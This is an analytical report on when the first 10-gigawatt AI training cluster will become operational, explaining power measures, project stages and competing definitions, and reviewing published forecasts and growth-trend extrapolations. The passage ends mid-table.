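# Forecasting when 10-gigawatt AI training clusters will become operational

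## What a 10-gigawatt training cluster is, and when it counts as operational

A training cluster is a large group of computer chips that work together to produce one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The chips sit in a data centre, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* defines as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. Companies usually state an AI data centre's size in units of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run there.

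One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW). That is enough to power about a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ten gigawatts is a little less than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Gigawatts measure how fast a site uses energy, so its total consumption also depends on how long it runs. A 10 GW site running at full power for a year would consume 87.6 terawatt-hours, about half of what all US data centres used in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

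The largest AI data centres at the end of 2026 draw about one gigawatt, and companies have announced campuses of up to ten. Two people who agree about construction can still give dates years apart for the first 10 GW cluster if they mean different things by "10 gigawatts" or "operational".

### What the chips do and how power reaches them

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. No single chip could do this in a useful time, so engineers divide the work among many thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging their partial results. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in a 150 MW data centre. The chips form a training cluster because a dedicated "back-end" network connects them. It gives each chip 800 gigabits per second for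 traffic with the other chips, four times what the chip gets for everything else. Because one slow chip holds up the whole job, when a piece of electrical equipment nears its limit, Meta turns down every chip it feeds by the same amount.

Chips that exchange this much data need to be close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet about two metres tall, holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary data centre rack uses about ten. Liquid has to carry the heat to outdoor equipment that releases it. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and much of the public evidence about these sites comes from counting its fans.

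Electricity travels from a power plant over high-voltage lines to a substation at the campus, where transformers lower the voltage. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during training, it then passes through switchgear, uninterruptible power supplies that bridge short outages, and distribution units for each floor or row before reaching the racks. The processor runs at about one volt. Each device limits how much power can reach the equipment downstream of it. In Meta's data centre, the main switchboards handle about 3 MW each, so a 10 GW campus with the same design would need more than 3,300 of them.

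Some campuses also have on-site power plants, which can supply them before a full grid connection is ready. Most campuses have backup generators, usually diesel, which run only when the main supply fails.

### IT power, facility power and actual draw

IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware alone: servers, network and storage. Some companies write it as "IT-GW". Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio between them is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

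facility power = IT power × PUE

A cluster with 8 GW of IT power and a PUE of 1.25 needs 10 GW of facility power. From here on, "10 gigawatts" means facility power unless otherwise noted.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At those ratios, 10 GW of facility power would support 8.3 GW or 7.1 GW of computing hardware, while 10 GW of IT power would require 12 to 14 GW of supply. These are peak ratios, which compare facility capacity with IT capacity. Companies more often publish yearly averages, such as Google's 1.09 for 2025. The averages are lower because cooling needs the most power on a few hot days, so they understate the supply a data center needs at its peak.

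Actual draw is lower still, because chips sit idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (O'Brien, 2026) gives a wider range of 50–80% for giant sites, depending partly on how much of the floor has working equipment. A finished campus that counts as 10 GW might therefore draw only 5 to 8 GW on average.

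Company documents and news reports also use two other figures, server power and generation capacity, which readers easily confuse with the ones above. Server power is lower than IT power because it excludes network and storage equipment; Epoch AI multiplies it by 1.14 to get IT power. Generation capacity is higher than IT power. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes an off-grid OpenAI campus in Texas with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The engines total over 2.1 GW, about 1.5 times the IT power. Some of the surplus must go to cooling, and the rest presumably allows engines to be stopped for repair. At that ratio, a 10 GW power plant would support about 6.6 GW of IT power.

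Analysts measure computing capacity separately from these figures, by converting different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), gets about 50% more H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. So the first site to reach 10 GW may not have the most computing capacity in the world when it does.

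### The stages of a project

A data centre project goes through roughly these stages. The lead time of a stage or a piece of equipment is the time from starting the stage, or ordering the equipment, to having the result in use.

1. **Land.** The developer finds a site, raises money and buys or leases the ground. Clearing it is the first step that satellites can see.
2. **Permits.** Local authorities approve the buildings, the water use and the air pollution. Even a grid-powered site normally needs an air permit, because of its diesel backup generators.
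3. **Power contract.** The developer agrees a supply with a utility or arranges on-site generation. A grid supply requires interconnection: the grid operator studies the new load, approves it and builds whatever lines and substations it needs.
4. **Construction.** Builders put up the halls, the cooling and the campus substation.
5. **First power.** Electricity reaches a finished building. Land, building and electrical supply without chips make up a powered shell.
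6. **Chip installation.** Technicians bring in the racks and connect the network. Meta's engineers had to plan for a new generation of chips 6 to 12 months before it was generally available, working from the vendor's projections.
7. **Testing.** The operator runs the grid-connection tests, then measures what the chips really consume and resets their power limits.
8. **Full load.** Every building can run at its planned capacity.

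Building a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid side takes 5 to 10 years, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026). As a result, some developers end up with a finished building but no grid connection. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data centre begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then.

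The stages also overlap on a big campus, where one building may be at full load while another has no roof. Capacity arrives in steps, so any single opening date is a matter of choice. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the database's record of the Memphis site, dates the land clearing to February 2025 and puts IT power at 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June 2026, with a third building still to come.

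### Four events that go by the same name

**A fleet total** is the easiest to reach. A company's fleet is all the computing capacity it uses, at every site and for every purpose, including answering customers' questions. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had 1.5 GW of active power in mid-2026. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* puts its number of data centres at 51, an average of about 30 MW each. A fleet could likewise pass 10 GW without any single site reaching 1 GW. Some fleet figures also include power that is contracted but not yet active. The Energy Mag reports that CoreWeave had about 3.7 GW under contract at the time, well over twice its active power.

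**A campus** is a group of nearby data centre buildings under one owner or operator. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) uses the word in this sense for a site in Ohio. The buildings need not work on one job. In *Data Center Dataset Schema and Definitions*, a guide to data from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Scollard allows a campus to host several separate data centres. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are less than about 10 km apart and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, so its full capacity does not measure how much any one of them can use for training.

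**Linked sites** are separate campuses joined by long-distance fibre so that they can share one training run. No one place has to supply all the power, but the network can fail at more points, as Epoch AI points out. Google has a reputation for this approach. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called the older Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in operation, leaving aside Google, which it described as a "master of multi-datacenter-training".

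**A single-site training cluster** is the most demanding definition. All 10 GW must be on one campus, and the chips must be networked closely enough to train one model together. The largest such cluster in September 2025 was Colossus 1, with about 300 MW.

A 10 GW single-site cluster is by definition on a campus of at least 10 GW, and if one company uses all of it, that company has a 10 GW fleet. But a 10 GW fleet or campus is not necessarily a training cluster. A company can train one model across a 10 GW fleet only if it has linked the sites and kept the capacity free from other work. Linked sites can total 10 GW without including a large campus. A 10 GW campus is a training cluster only if its owner has extended the back-end network across the buildings, which a landlord with several tenants has little reason to do. It is hard to predict whether linked sites or a single campus will reach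 10 GW first, because linked sites need fibre and difficult software, while a single campus needs an enormous local power supply.

### What "operational" can mean

The weakest meaning of "operational" is that the first building has power. Epoch AI uses "first operational" this way, for the first sign of a live electrical load, and separately records when a campus passes 1 GW. Even at today's sizes, a campus can take a long time to go from first power to full capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would start running in March 2026 and the whole site 18 months later, in September 2027. A 10 GW campus would be about three times as big as Fairwater.

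The claim that a cluster's full capacity is powered is much stronger, though buildings with power but no chips would satisfy it. The claim that the chips are installed is stronger still and harder to check from outside. In March 2026, four buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, looked more or less complete, but Epoch AI counted only two as operational, partly because fewer cars were parked beside the other two.

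The last meaning of "operational" is that a training run is under way. This can happen soon after chips arrive. At Colossus 1, training started just 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia's account as relayed by Lockwood. A run that started so soon presumably began on a fraction of the cluster, so a cluster may count as operational in this sense before it is complete.

The date when Colossus 2 became a gigawatt cluster depends on which measure is used. On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that it was "now operational" and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Four months later Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted about 1.3 GW of gas turbines supplying the site, a measure of power supply rather than cooling.

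| Date in 2026 | Measure | Colossus 2 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | IT power | 239 MW | Epoch AI |
| 17 January | Unspecified | 1 GW | Musk |
| January | Cooling capacity | 350 MW | Tom's Hardware |
| Mid-May | On-site generation | about 1.3 GW | Cleanview |
| 15 June | Server power | at least 830 MW | Epoch AI |
| 15 June | IT power | 946 MW | Epoch AI |

The date Colossus 2 became a 1 GW cluster depends on the definition. Musk's announcement puts it in January 2026. Measured by facility power, the cluster crossed 1 GW between early April and mid-June, when its IT power rose from 490 MW to 946 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, those figures correspond to about 690 MW and 1.3 GW of facility power. Measured by IT power, it had not reached 1 GW by June, and Epoch AI projects that it will in early 2027. If the whole gigawatt has to be available to train one model, the cluster may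 never qualify, because of the arrangement with three users. The first three definitions give dates spread over about 13 months, for a cluster a tenth of the size in question.

### A question with one answer

Forecasters deal with this by defining in advance what will count. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) specifies US sites, a named database and the column to read, which gives facility power. But it covers the largest *announced* data centre, so a planned site with no electricity supply could determine the answer. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* requires capacity to be operating, but counts the total across OpenAI's data centres. Mantic's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* is the most carefully worded of these questions. It defines where space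 begins, excludes the capacity of the solar panels and requires 30 days of continuous operation from each facility, but it also counts a total, in this case across all operators.

A question for the event that matters here could run as follows:

> On what date will a single campus, anywhere in the world, first complete 30 consecutive days as an operational 10-gigawatt training cluster? Throughout those 30 days, the campus must have at least 10 GW of facility power capacity in operation, AI chips installed and running in every building that counts towards the total, and a network that allows one company to train one model on at least 90% of those chips. The power figure is Epoch AI's central estimate, unless the operator has given a different figure in a regulatory filing.

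The 10 GW threshold refers to capacity, not average consumption, because a campus running at 60–80% of capacity would need 12.5–16.7 GW of capacity to average 10 GW. The definition of "a single campus" can follow Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb. The criterion for use is based on what the cluster is able to do, since companies seldom disclose which chips trained which model.

The weakest part of judging whether a cluster qualifies is the evidence of its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a campus it lists at 10 GW could plausibly have anywhere from 7 to 14 GW. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, mostly in the United States, so a cluster in China might qualify some time before outside observers could show it.

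A hypothetical campus illustrates how much each term matters. It powers its first building in January 2030, then steadily adds 2 GW of facility power a year. Its owner installs chips as the power arrives and also has 4 GW at other sites.

| Wording | Date on which the invented campus or its owner qualifies |
|---|---|
| First building of a planned 10 GW campus has power | January 2030 |
| Owner's fleet reaches 10 GW | January 2033 |
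| Campus reaches 10 GW of facility power (the model question) | January 2035 |
| Campus reaches 10 GW of IT power, at a PUE of 1.25 | April 2036 |
| Campus averages 10 GW of actual draw, at 70% use | early 2037 |

The construction schedule is the same in every row, but the dates differ by seven years. The model question's date also depends on the owner networking the whole campus for training. If the owner instead rents half of it to other companies, the campus still reaches 10 GW in January 2035, but the training cluster on it does not.

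## What forecasters have predicted, and how the predictions stand

Published forecasts for the first 10 GW cluster, or a similar-sounding milestone, range from 2027 to the early 2030s. Most are about a slightly different event from the one in the model question, so each has to be judged by its own criteria.

All of these forecasts can be compared with the size of today's largest sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene campus with 824 MW. At Epoch AI's usual PUEs, the first two have about 1.2 and 1.3 GW of facility power. The largest planned site on its list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, due in 2028 with 2,263 MW of IT power, or roughly 2.7 GW of facility power.

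### Forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known early forecast in June 2024. It appears in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, as a table of the largest training clusters to 2030:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW |
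| about 2024 | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW |
| about 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| about 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| about 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner extended a single trend, in which the computation used to train leading models had been growing about tenfold every two years. He started from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and applied that growth rate to later clusters. He assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, so power grows as fast as computing capacity in his projection.

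The 2026 row has held up well. The largest campuses passed 1 GW of facility power in 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that Abilene would have about a million H100-equivalents at its full planned size of 1.2 GW.

The prediction came out right partly because two errors offset each other, though. The starting point was too low, since later estimates put the GPT-4 cluster at 20 to 30 MW. The growth rate for power was too high, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Figures from Vladimir Nesov, discussed below, suggest that computation per watt has roughly doubled every two years. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth in computing needs only fivefold growth in power, and a 1 GW cluster in 2026 would grow to 10 GW around 2029.

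The 2028 row now looks very unlikely. It needs almost four times the facility power planned for Fairwater.

Aschenbrenner saw early that power would be a tighter limit than chips, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts this among his successful predictions. But he expected a quick solution. He wrote that a 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of US natural gas production, and that efficient gas plants take about two years to build. Dubach reports that lead times for the largest gas turbines have since reached six years.

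The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a lower forecast later in 2024. Its series *Compute in America* projected that the largest clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030, with around a million chips. IFP expected them to be spread over several campuses, because few places can deliver gigawatts to one site.

IFP also explained why companies could not avoid bigger clusters by training for longer. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, yet its cluster was only six times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and it made better use of the chips. IFP worked out how much of this slack remained:

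- Perfect use of the chips, which nobody can achieve, would cut the required cluster size by a factor of 2.5.
- Longer runs could cut it by a further factor of 4.4. Beyond about 14 months, a company would do better to wait and start on newer hardware.

Together these make a factor of 11. With training computation growing fivefold a year, that is worth only 18 months.

IFP's deadline is still years away, but one of the plans it relied on has slipped or changed. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly preparing a 5 GW supercomputer for 2028, but Epoch AI lists nothing close to that size for that year. The Wisconsin site, which IFP described as a cluster of just over 100 MW, has grown and is now called Fairwater.

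### Forecasts from early and mid-2025

The next forecasts are about either what AI companies would want or what anyone could build. Lynette Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (2025) is about what could be built. Bye judged that at least one 5 GW site in the United States by 2030 was possible, that more than three was "highly unlikely", and that there might be none.

Bye worried less about money and chips than about electricity. A gigawatt of data centre cost about $30 billion, two-thirds of it for chips, so 5 GW would cost around $150 billion. The largest companies could afford that if they spent half their investment budgets on it. But a 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida had taken five years to finish after receiving its permit, and the United States had built only one other plant of similar size in 25 years. Bye's forecast is still open. It also allowed for between a handful and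 a few dozen possible 1 GW sites by 2030, and the low end of that range now looks safe.

RAND, a US research institute, based its projection on demand. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025) projected that a training run could need up to 1 GW in a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030 if training computation kept growing at its recent pace. TweakTown quotes the passage in *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. The 10 GW in that headline is the extra power that all AI data centres together might need in 2025, which is easy to confuse with the figures for a single location.

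Single sites reached 1 GW about two years earlier than RAND forecast. This does not justify moving RAND's 8 GW forecast from 2030 to 2028, because that would require a site three times the size of Fairwater by then. RAND's forecast also depends on training growth, and a site with 1 GW of capacity has not necessarily hosted a 1 GW training run.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projected that the company, which makes the Claude models, would need a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028 to develop a single advanced model. It projected that the whole US AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The document argues for faster permits and more power plants, so Anthropic had a reason to choose high numbers, though it also knew its own training plans better than outsiders did.

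The 2027 figure is achievable. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* projects that Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with two other users, will have 1,531 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 GW of facility power, in early 2027. The 2028 figure is nearly twice that of the largest planned site on the list.

In August 2025 EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, published *Scaling Intelligence* with Epoch AI. According to S&P Global, the report's main forecast was that the largest training runs would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW at the time. Modern Power Systems reported only the lower end of the 2030 range, as "more than 4 GW", which hides how wide the range is.

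The method rests on a simple relation:

power needed = training computation ÷ (length of the run × computation per unit of energy)

Training runs had been getting 26% to 50% longer each year. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that this growth will slow to 10% to 20% a year, since many runs already exceed 100 days and developers want to try new ideas quickly. Shorter runs need more power to do the same amount of computation. At the midpoints of those ranges, the slowdown alone would make the power needed after five years about 2.5 times what it would be if runs kept lengthening at the earlier rate.

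The forecast range for 2030 includes a 10 GW training run. At the top of the range, the largest run would grow from 2 GW in 2028 to 16 GW in 2030, passing 10 GW around the middle of 2029. At the bottom, it would pass 10 GW in 2031. Epoch AI separately extrapolated from past AI supercomputers and projected 9 GW in June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Bye cites an earlier Epoch AI figure of 6 GW for a training run in 2030.

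Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a US national project could, by the end of 2027, carry out the training run otherwise expected at the end of the decade. Merely pooling the country's existing computing under one organisation would bring the run forward by about a year. The forecast depends on a political decision as much as on construction, and it gives no date for companies building separately.

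### The autumn 2025 exchange over OpenAI's 10 gigawatts

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia announced a letter of intent to deploy "at least 10 gigawatts of AI datacenters". A letter of intent states that the parties plan to make a deal, but it usually does not bind them on the main terms. The letter gave a date for the first gigawatt (the second half of 2026) but not for the tenth.

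On Twitter, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, read the announcement as a sign of "10GW AI training runs", probably for models 20 to 100 times larger than GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He noted that there was still no timeline and that nobody had said how many years the investment would cover, but he expected "the 10GW OpenAI cluster" to become operational around 2027–2028. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the forecast in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money* (2025), a round-up of the week's deals.

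Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, replied in the post's comments that there was no 10 GW OpenAI cluster. Nesov wrote that Nvidia had offered to invest as OpenAI added each gigawatt across all its data centres, which would not form a single training system. Nesov added that most of what OpenAI was building was not for training its largest models, because it also needed a great deal of computing to serve its users and run smaller experiments.

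Nesov then made a forecast of his own, starting from the largest training systems of earlier years. The power figures cover the whole site:

| Year | Chips | Computing speed (operations per second) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 22 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 150 MW |
| 2026 | 400,000 Nvidia GB200 or GB300 | 1 × 10²¹ | 900 MW |

Power grew 6.8-fold in the first two years and sixfold in the next two. Nesov rounded this to sixfold every two years, or about 2.5 times a year. Computing speed grew about twelvefold every two years, so computation per watt doubled in that time.

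Another sixfold step would give a 5.4 GW system in 2028, but Nesov doubted that anyone would build it. Around the time of the Nvidia deal, OpenAI had announced five new sites for Stargate, its data centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. Together with the Abilene site, these would provide 7 GW over three years, an average of less than 1.2 GW per site. Nesov treated the 7 GW as a soft upper limit on what OpenAI would build in that time, and concluded that the largest training systems of 2027–2028 would be closer to 2 GW than 5 GW.

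Nesov reasoned that a company planning a 5 GW training run would be building larger individual sites than OpenAI was. One large site gives a company more options than several smaller ones, because it can also handle unusual training methods that need the chips to exchange a lot of data. A company might still train across smaller sites by joining some of them with fast fibre, or by using kinds of training that need little communication between sites.

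Another commenter objected that OpenAI had already committed the $400 billion for these sites, and that press reports said it planned to exceed 7 GW. The objection has some merit, because NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* (2026) puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW of Nvidia computing through 2030. A limit on OpenAI's total plans would therefore have been wrong. But Nesov's limit applied to the next three years, and the conclusion about individual systems still fits the evidence.

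Wildeford withdrew the forecast. "I spoke too quickly in my Twitter thread", he wrote. He said he had been confused about the deal and would publish updated predictions later. Mowshowitz then marked the forecast as withdrawn in the post.

Wildeford's date would have been ambitious even if the 10 GW had been a single cluster. If the power of the largest system grows sixfold every two years from 900 MW in 2026, it reaches 10 GW around 2029. If it is only 2 GW in 2028 and growth continues at that slower pace, it reaches 10 GW around 2032.

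Nesov's forecast looks good so far. Fairwater's 2.7 GW is somewhat more than the 2 GW forecast and about half of what the old trend would give. The forecast for 2026 was a little low for the largest campuses, which now have 1.2 to 1.3 GW of facility power, although Colossus 2 divides its capacity among three users.

Nesov also expected a slowdown because of funding. His *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), written before the exchange, extrapolates the trend to a training system costing $140 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $770 billion by 2030, which he thought nobody would pay for unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. At Bye's $30 billion a gigawatt, a 10 GW cluster would cost about $300 billion, which is between Nesov's figures for 2028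 and 2030, the years when he expected funding to become the limit.

### Forecasts since October 2025

A few weeks after the exchange, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, gave a similar forecast for a single site on the *All-In* podcast. All-In Predictions, a website that tracks the hosts' claims, quotes him as saying that a 10 GW data centre was "probably five years" away, an off-the-cuff estimate that he interrupted with "I don't know". He expected 2 to 3 GW in 2026–2027 and about 5 GW over the next couple of years. The 2026–2027 forecast could still prove correct, since Colossus 2 should pass 2 GW of facility power in 2027.

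The boldest forecast from 2026 is for a company's total capacity rather than a single cluster. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* argues that SpaceX, whose AI business runs Colossus 2, can reach 10 GW in 2027. Much of the case is commercial. Microsoft has signed contracts in 2026 for 10 GW of data centre capacity, but most of it arrives in late 2027 and 2028, so Microsoft needs other capacity until then. SemiAnalysis thinks it realistic that Microsoft would rent 3 GW from SpaceX at $50 billion per gigawatt a year, more than three times the rate Microsoft gets for the capacity OpenAI uses.

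That would enlarge SpaceX's fleet but not its training cluster, because Microsoft would use those 3 GW for its own customers. Colossus 2 should have only about 2.1 GW of facility power in early 2027, so most of the 10 GW would have to come from elsewhere.

Nesov returned to the subject in Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). This time he began with the fleet of a leading AI company and estimated how much of it would go to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The figures are IT power:

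| End of year | One company's fleet | Share used for pretraining | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 2027 |
| 2027 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2028 |
| 2028 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 2029 |
| 2029 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 2030 |
| 2030 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2031 |

The share stays between a quarter and a third because the newest chips are in demand for serving users, which leaves the previous generation for pretraining. Nesov scaled the fleet for the later years using SemiAnalysis's estimate of the world's total AI computing.

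Ten gigawatts of facility power is about 8 GW of IT power, a level pretraining would pass during 2030. This looks much earlier than the 2032 date implied by Nesov's 2025 argument. Part of the difference comes from a higher estimate of what companies will build. The rest comes from a change in what he is counting. The 5 GW of pretraining computing at the end of 2028 could be spread over several campuses, while the 2025 forecast was about the size of single training systems.

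Forecasting platforms have so far provided little information about when a 10 GW training cluster will start running. One could start without resolving any of the Good Judgment Open, FutureSearch or Mantic questions described earlier.

### Which disagreements are real

| Forecast | Event | Date given | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Largest training cluster reaches 1 GW, then 10 GW | about 2026, about 2028 | First reached by campuses; second very unlikely |
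| IFP, 2024 | 5 GW cluster, probably over several campuses | by 2030 | Open |
| Bye, 2025 | One to three US sites of 5 GW, or none | by 2030 | Open |
| RAND, 2025 | Training run needs up to 1 GW, then 8 GW, in one place | 2028, 2030 | Sites of 1 GW exist; second open |
| Anthropic, 2025 | One model needs a 2 GW, then a 5 GW, data centre | 2027, 2028 | First within reach; second about twice the largest tracked plan |
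| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest training run needs 1–2 GW, then 4–16 GW | 2028, 2030 | Sites for the first exist; second open |
| Wildeford, 2025 | 10 GW OpenAI cluster | 2027–2028 | Withdrawn |
| Nesov, 2025 | Largest training systems nearer 2 GW than 5 GW | 2027–2028 | Fits current plans |
| Sacks, 2025 | One 10 GW data centre | about 2030 | Open |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | SpaceX has 10 GW in total | 2027 | Open |
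| Nesov, 2026 | One company uses 11 GW of IT power for pretraining | end of 2030 | Open |

The widest gap in the table comes mostly from a difference in definition. SemiAnalysis expects 10 GW in 2027 for a company's fleet, while Nesov expected about 2 GW for a training system. Nesov's own 2026 forecast puts a leading company's fleet at 10 GW by the end of 2027. Wildeford's mistake was also one of definition, so one comment was enough to settle it.

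Anthropic, RAND and EPRI estimated how much power training would need, while Bye asked how much anyone could supply. A company that needs 5 GW and cannot get it may train a smaller model or link several sites, so Anthropic could be right about its needs even if no 5 GW site exists that year. The choice between IT power and facility power matters much less, since at 2.5-fold growth a year it shifts the date by about three months.

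Forecasters disagree mainly about growth after 2026. RAND, EPRI and Sacks expect the largest single runs or sites to keep growing at roughly the old rate, which puts 10 GW between 2029 and 2031. Nesov argued in 2025 that growth would slow because of cost and because companies prefer several medium-sized sites to one huge one. Current plans are closer to Nesov's view, since they only double the largest site between 2026 and 2028. Those plans could still change. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW of IT power in 16 months, so a site that nobody has started yet could be among the largest by the end of 2028.

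## Extending the growth trend

The simplest way to estimate a date is to measure how fast the largest site has been growing and assume it will keep growing at that rate. Aschenbrenner and Nesov both did this with very few data points. Epoch AI has since published about two years of dated measurements, which give a better estimate of the growth rate and show how uncertain that estimate is.

### The formula

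Something that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. The time to a target is therefore the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

months to target = doubling time in months × log₂(target ÷ current size)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. A site growing from 1 GW to 8 GW must double three times (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), so log₂(8) = 3. If it doubles every 10 months, it reaches 8 GW in 30 months. Some sources instead give an annual growth factor, which equals 2 raised to the power of (12 ÷ doubling time in months). Doubling every 10 months is the same as growing 2.3-fold a year.

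The starting and target cluster sizes must refer to the same kind of power. Epoch AI records IT power, so the target for a cluster with 10 GW of facility power is about 8 GW of IT power.

### What the measurements show

In September 2026, Epoch AI reviewed 308 dated milestones at 86 sites and found six occasions since mid-2024 when a site's IT power exceeded every earlier figure. It projected a seventh for 19 October, and by November its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the projected figure as New Carlisle's current capacity.

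| Date | Record holder | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| 23 June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| 23 December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| 23 March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| 19 October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the first six figures. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 10 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months.

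The computing capacity of the largest site has grown faster. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024, equivalent to growing 3.3-fold a year. It rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that period to 760,000 by the end of May 2026, and five different sites held the record in between.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier projection of 9 GW in June 2030, covers a longer period. The researchers collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, then fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they first ran. In these systems, power doubled about once a year and computing performance every nine months.

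The 9 GW projection extends these trends from Colossus 1 in March 2025. The projected system would have two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. The researchers thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, and that power would be the main constraint. The 9 GW is facility power, which includes cooling. At the same growth rate, power would pass 10 GW about two months later.

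### Why computing grows faster than power

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by its computation per watt, so the yearly growth factors multiply too. Pilz and colleagues found that power grew 2.0-fold a year and computation per watt 1.34-fold. Multiplying these gives 2.7, close to the 2.5 they measured directly for computing performance. Epoch AI's two records fit the same pattern, since dividing the 3.3-fold growth in computing by the 2.3-fold growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also reports that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year.

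Almost all of the gain in energy efficiency came from new chips. In the leading systems, performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year, while power per chip rose only about 1.25-fold. Better cooling contributed little, because the PUE in the study's estimates was already close to 1, the lowest possible value.

The seven-month trend is therefore the wrong one for forecasting power. Applying it to the 8 GW target gives July 2028, about nine months earlier than the power trend.

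### The dates this produces

Going from 1,037 MW to 8 GW means growing 7.7-fold, which is 2.95 doublings. At 10 months each, that takes 29.5 months.

Counting those months from 19 October 2026 gives early April 2029. Counting from mid-2026 would give the end of 2028, but New Carlisle did not reach 1,037 MW until October. The table shows the results for other doubling times and for a cluster with 10 GW of IT power instead of 8 GW.

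| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 8 GW of IT power | 10 GW of IT power |
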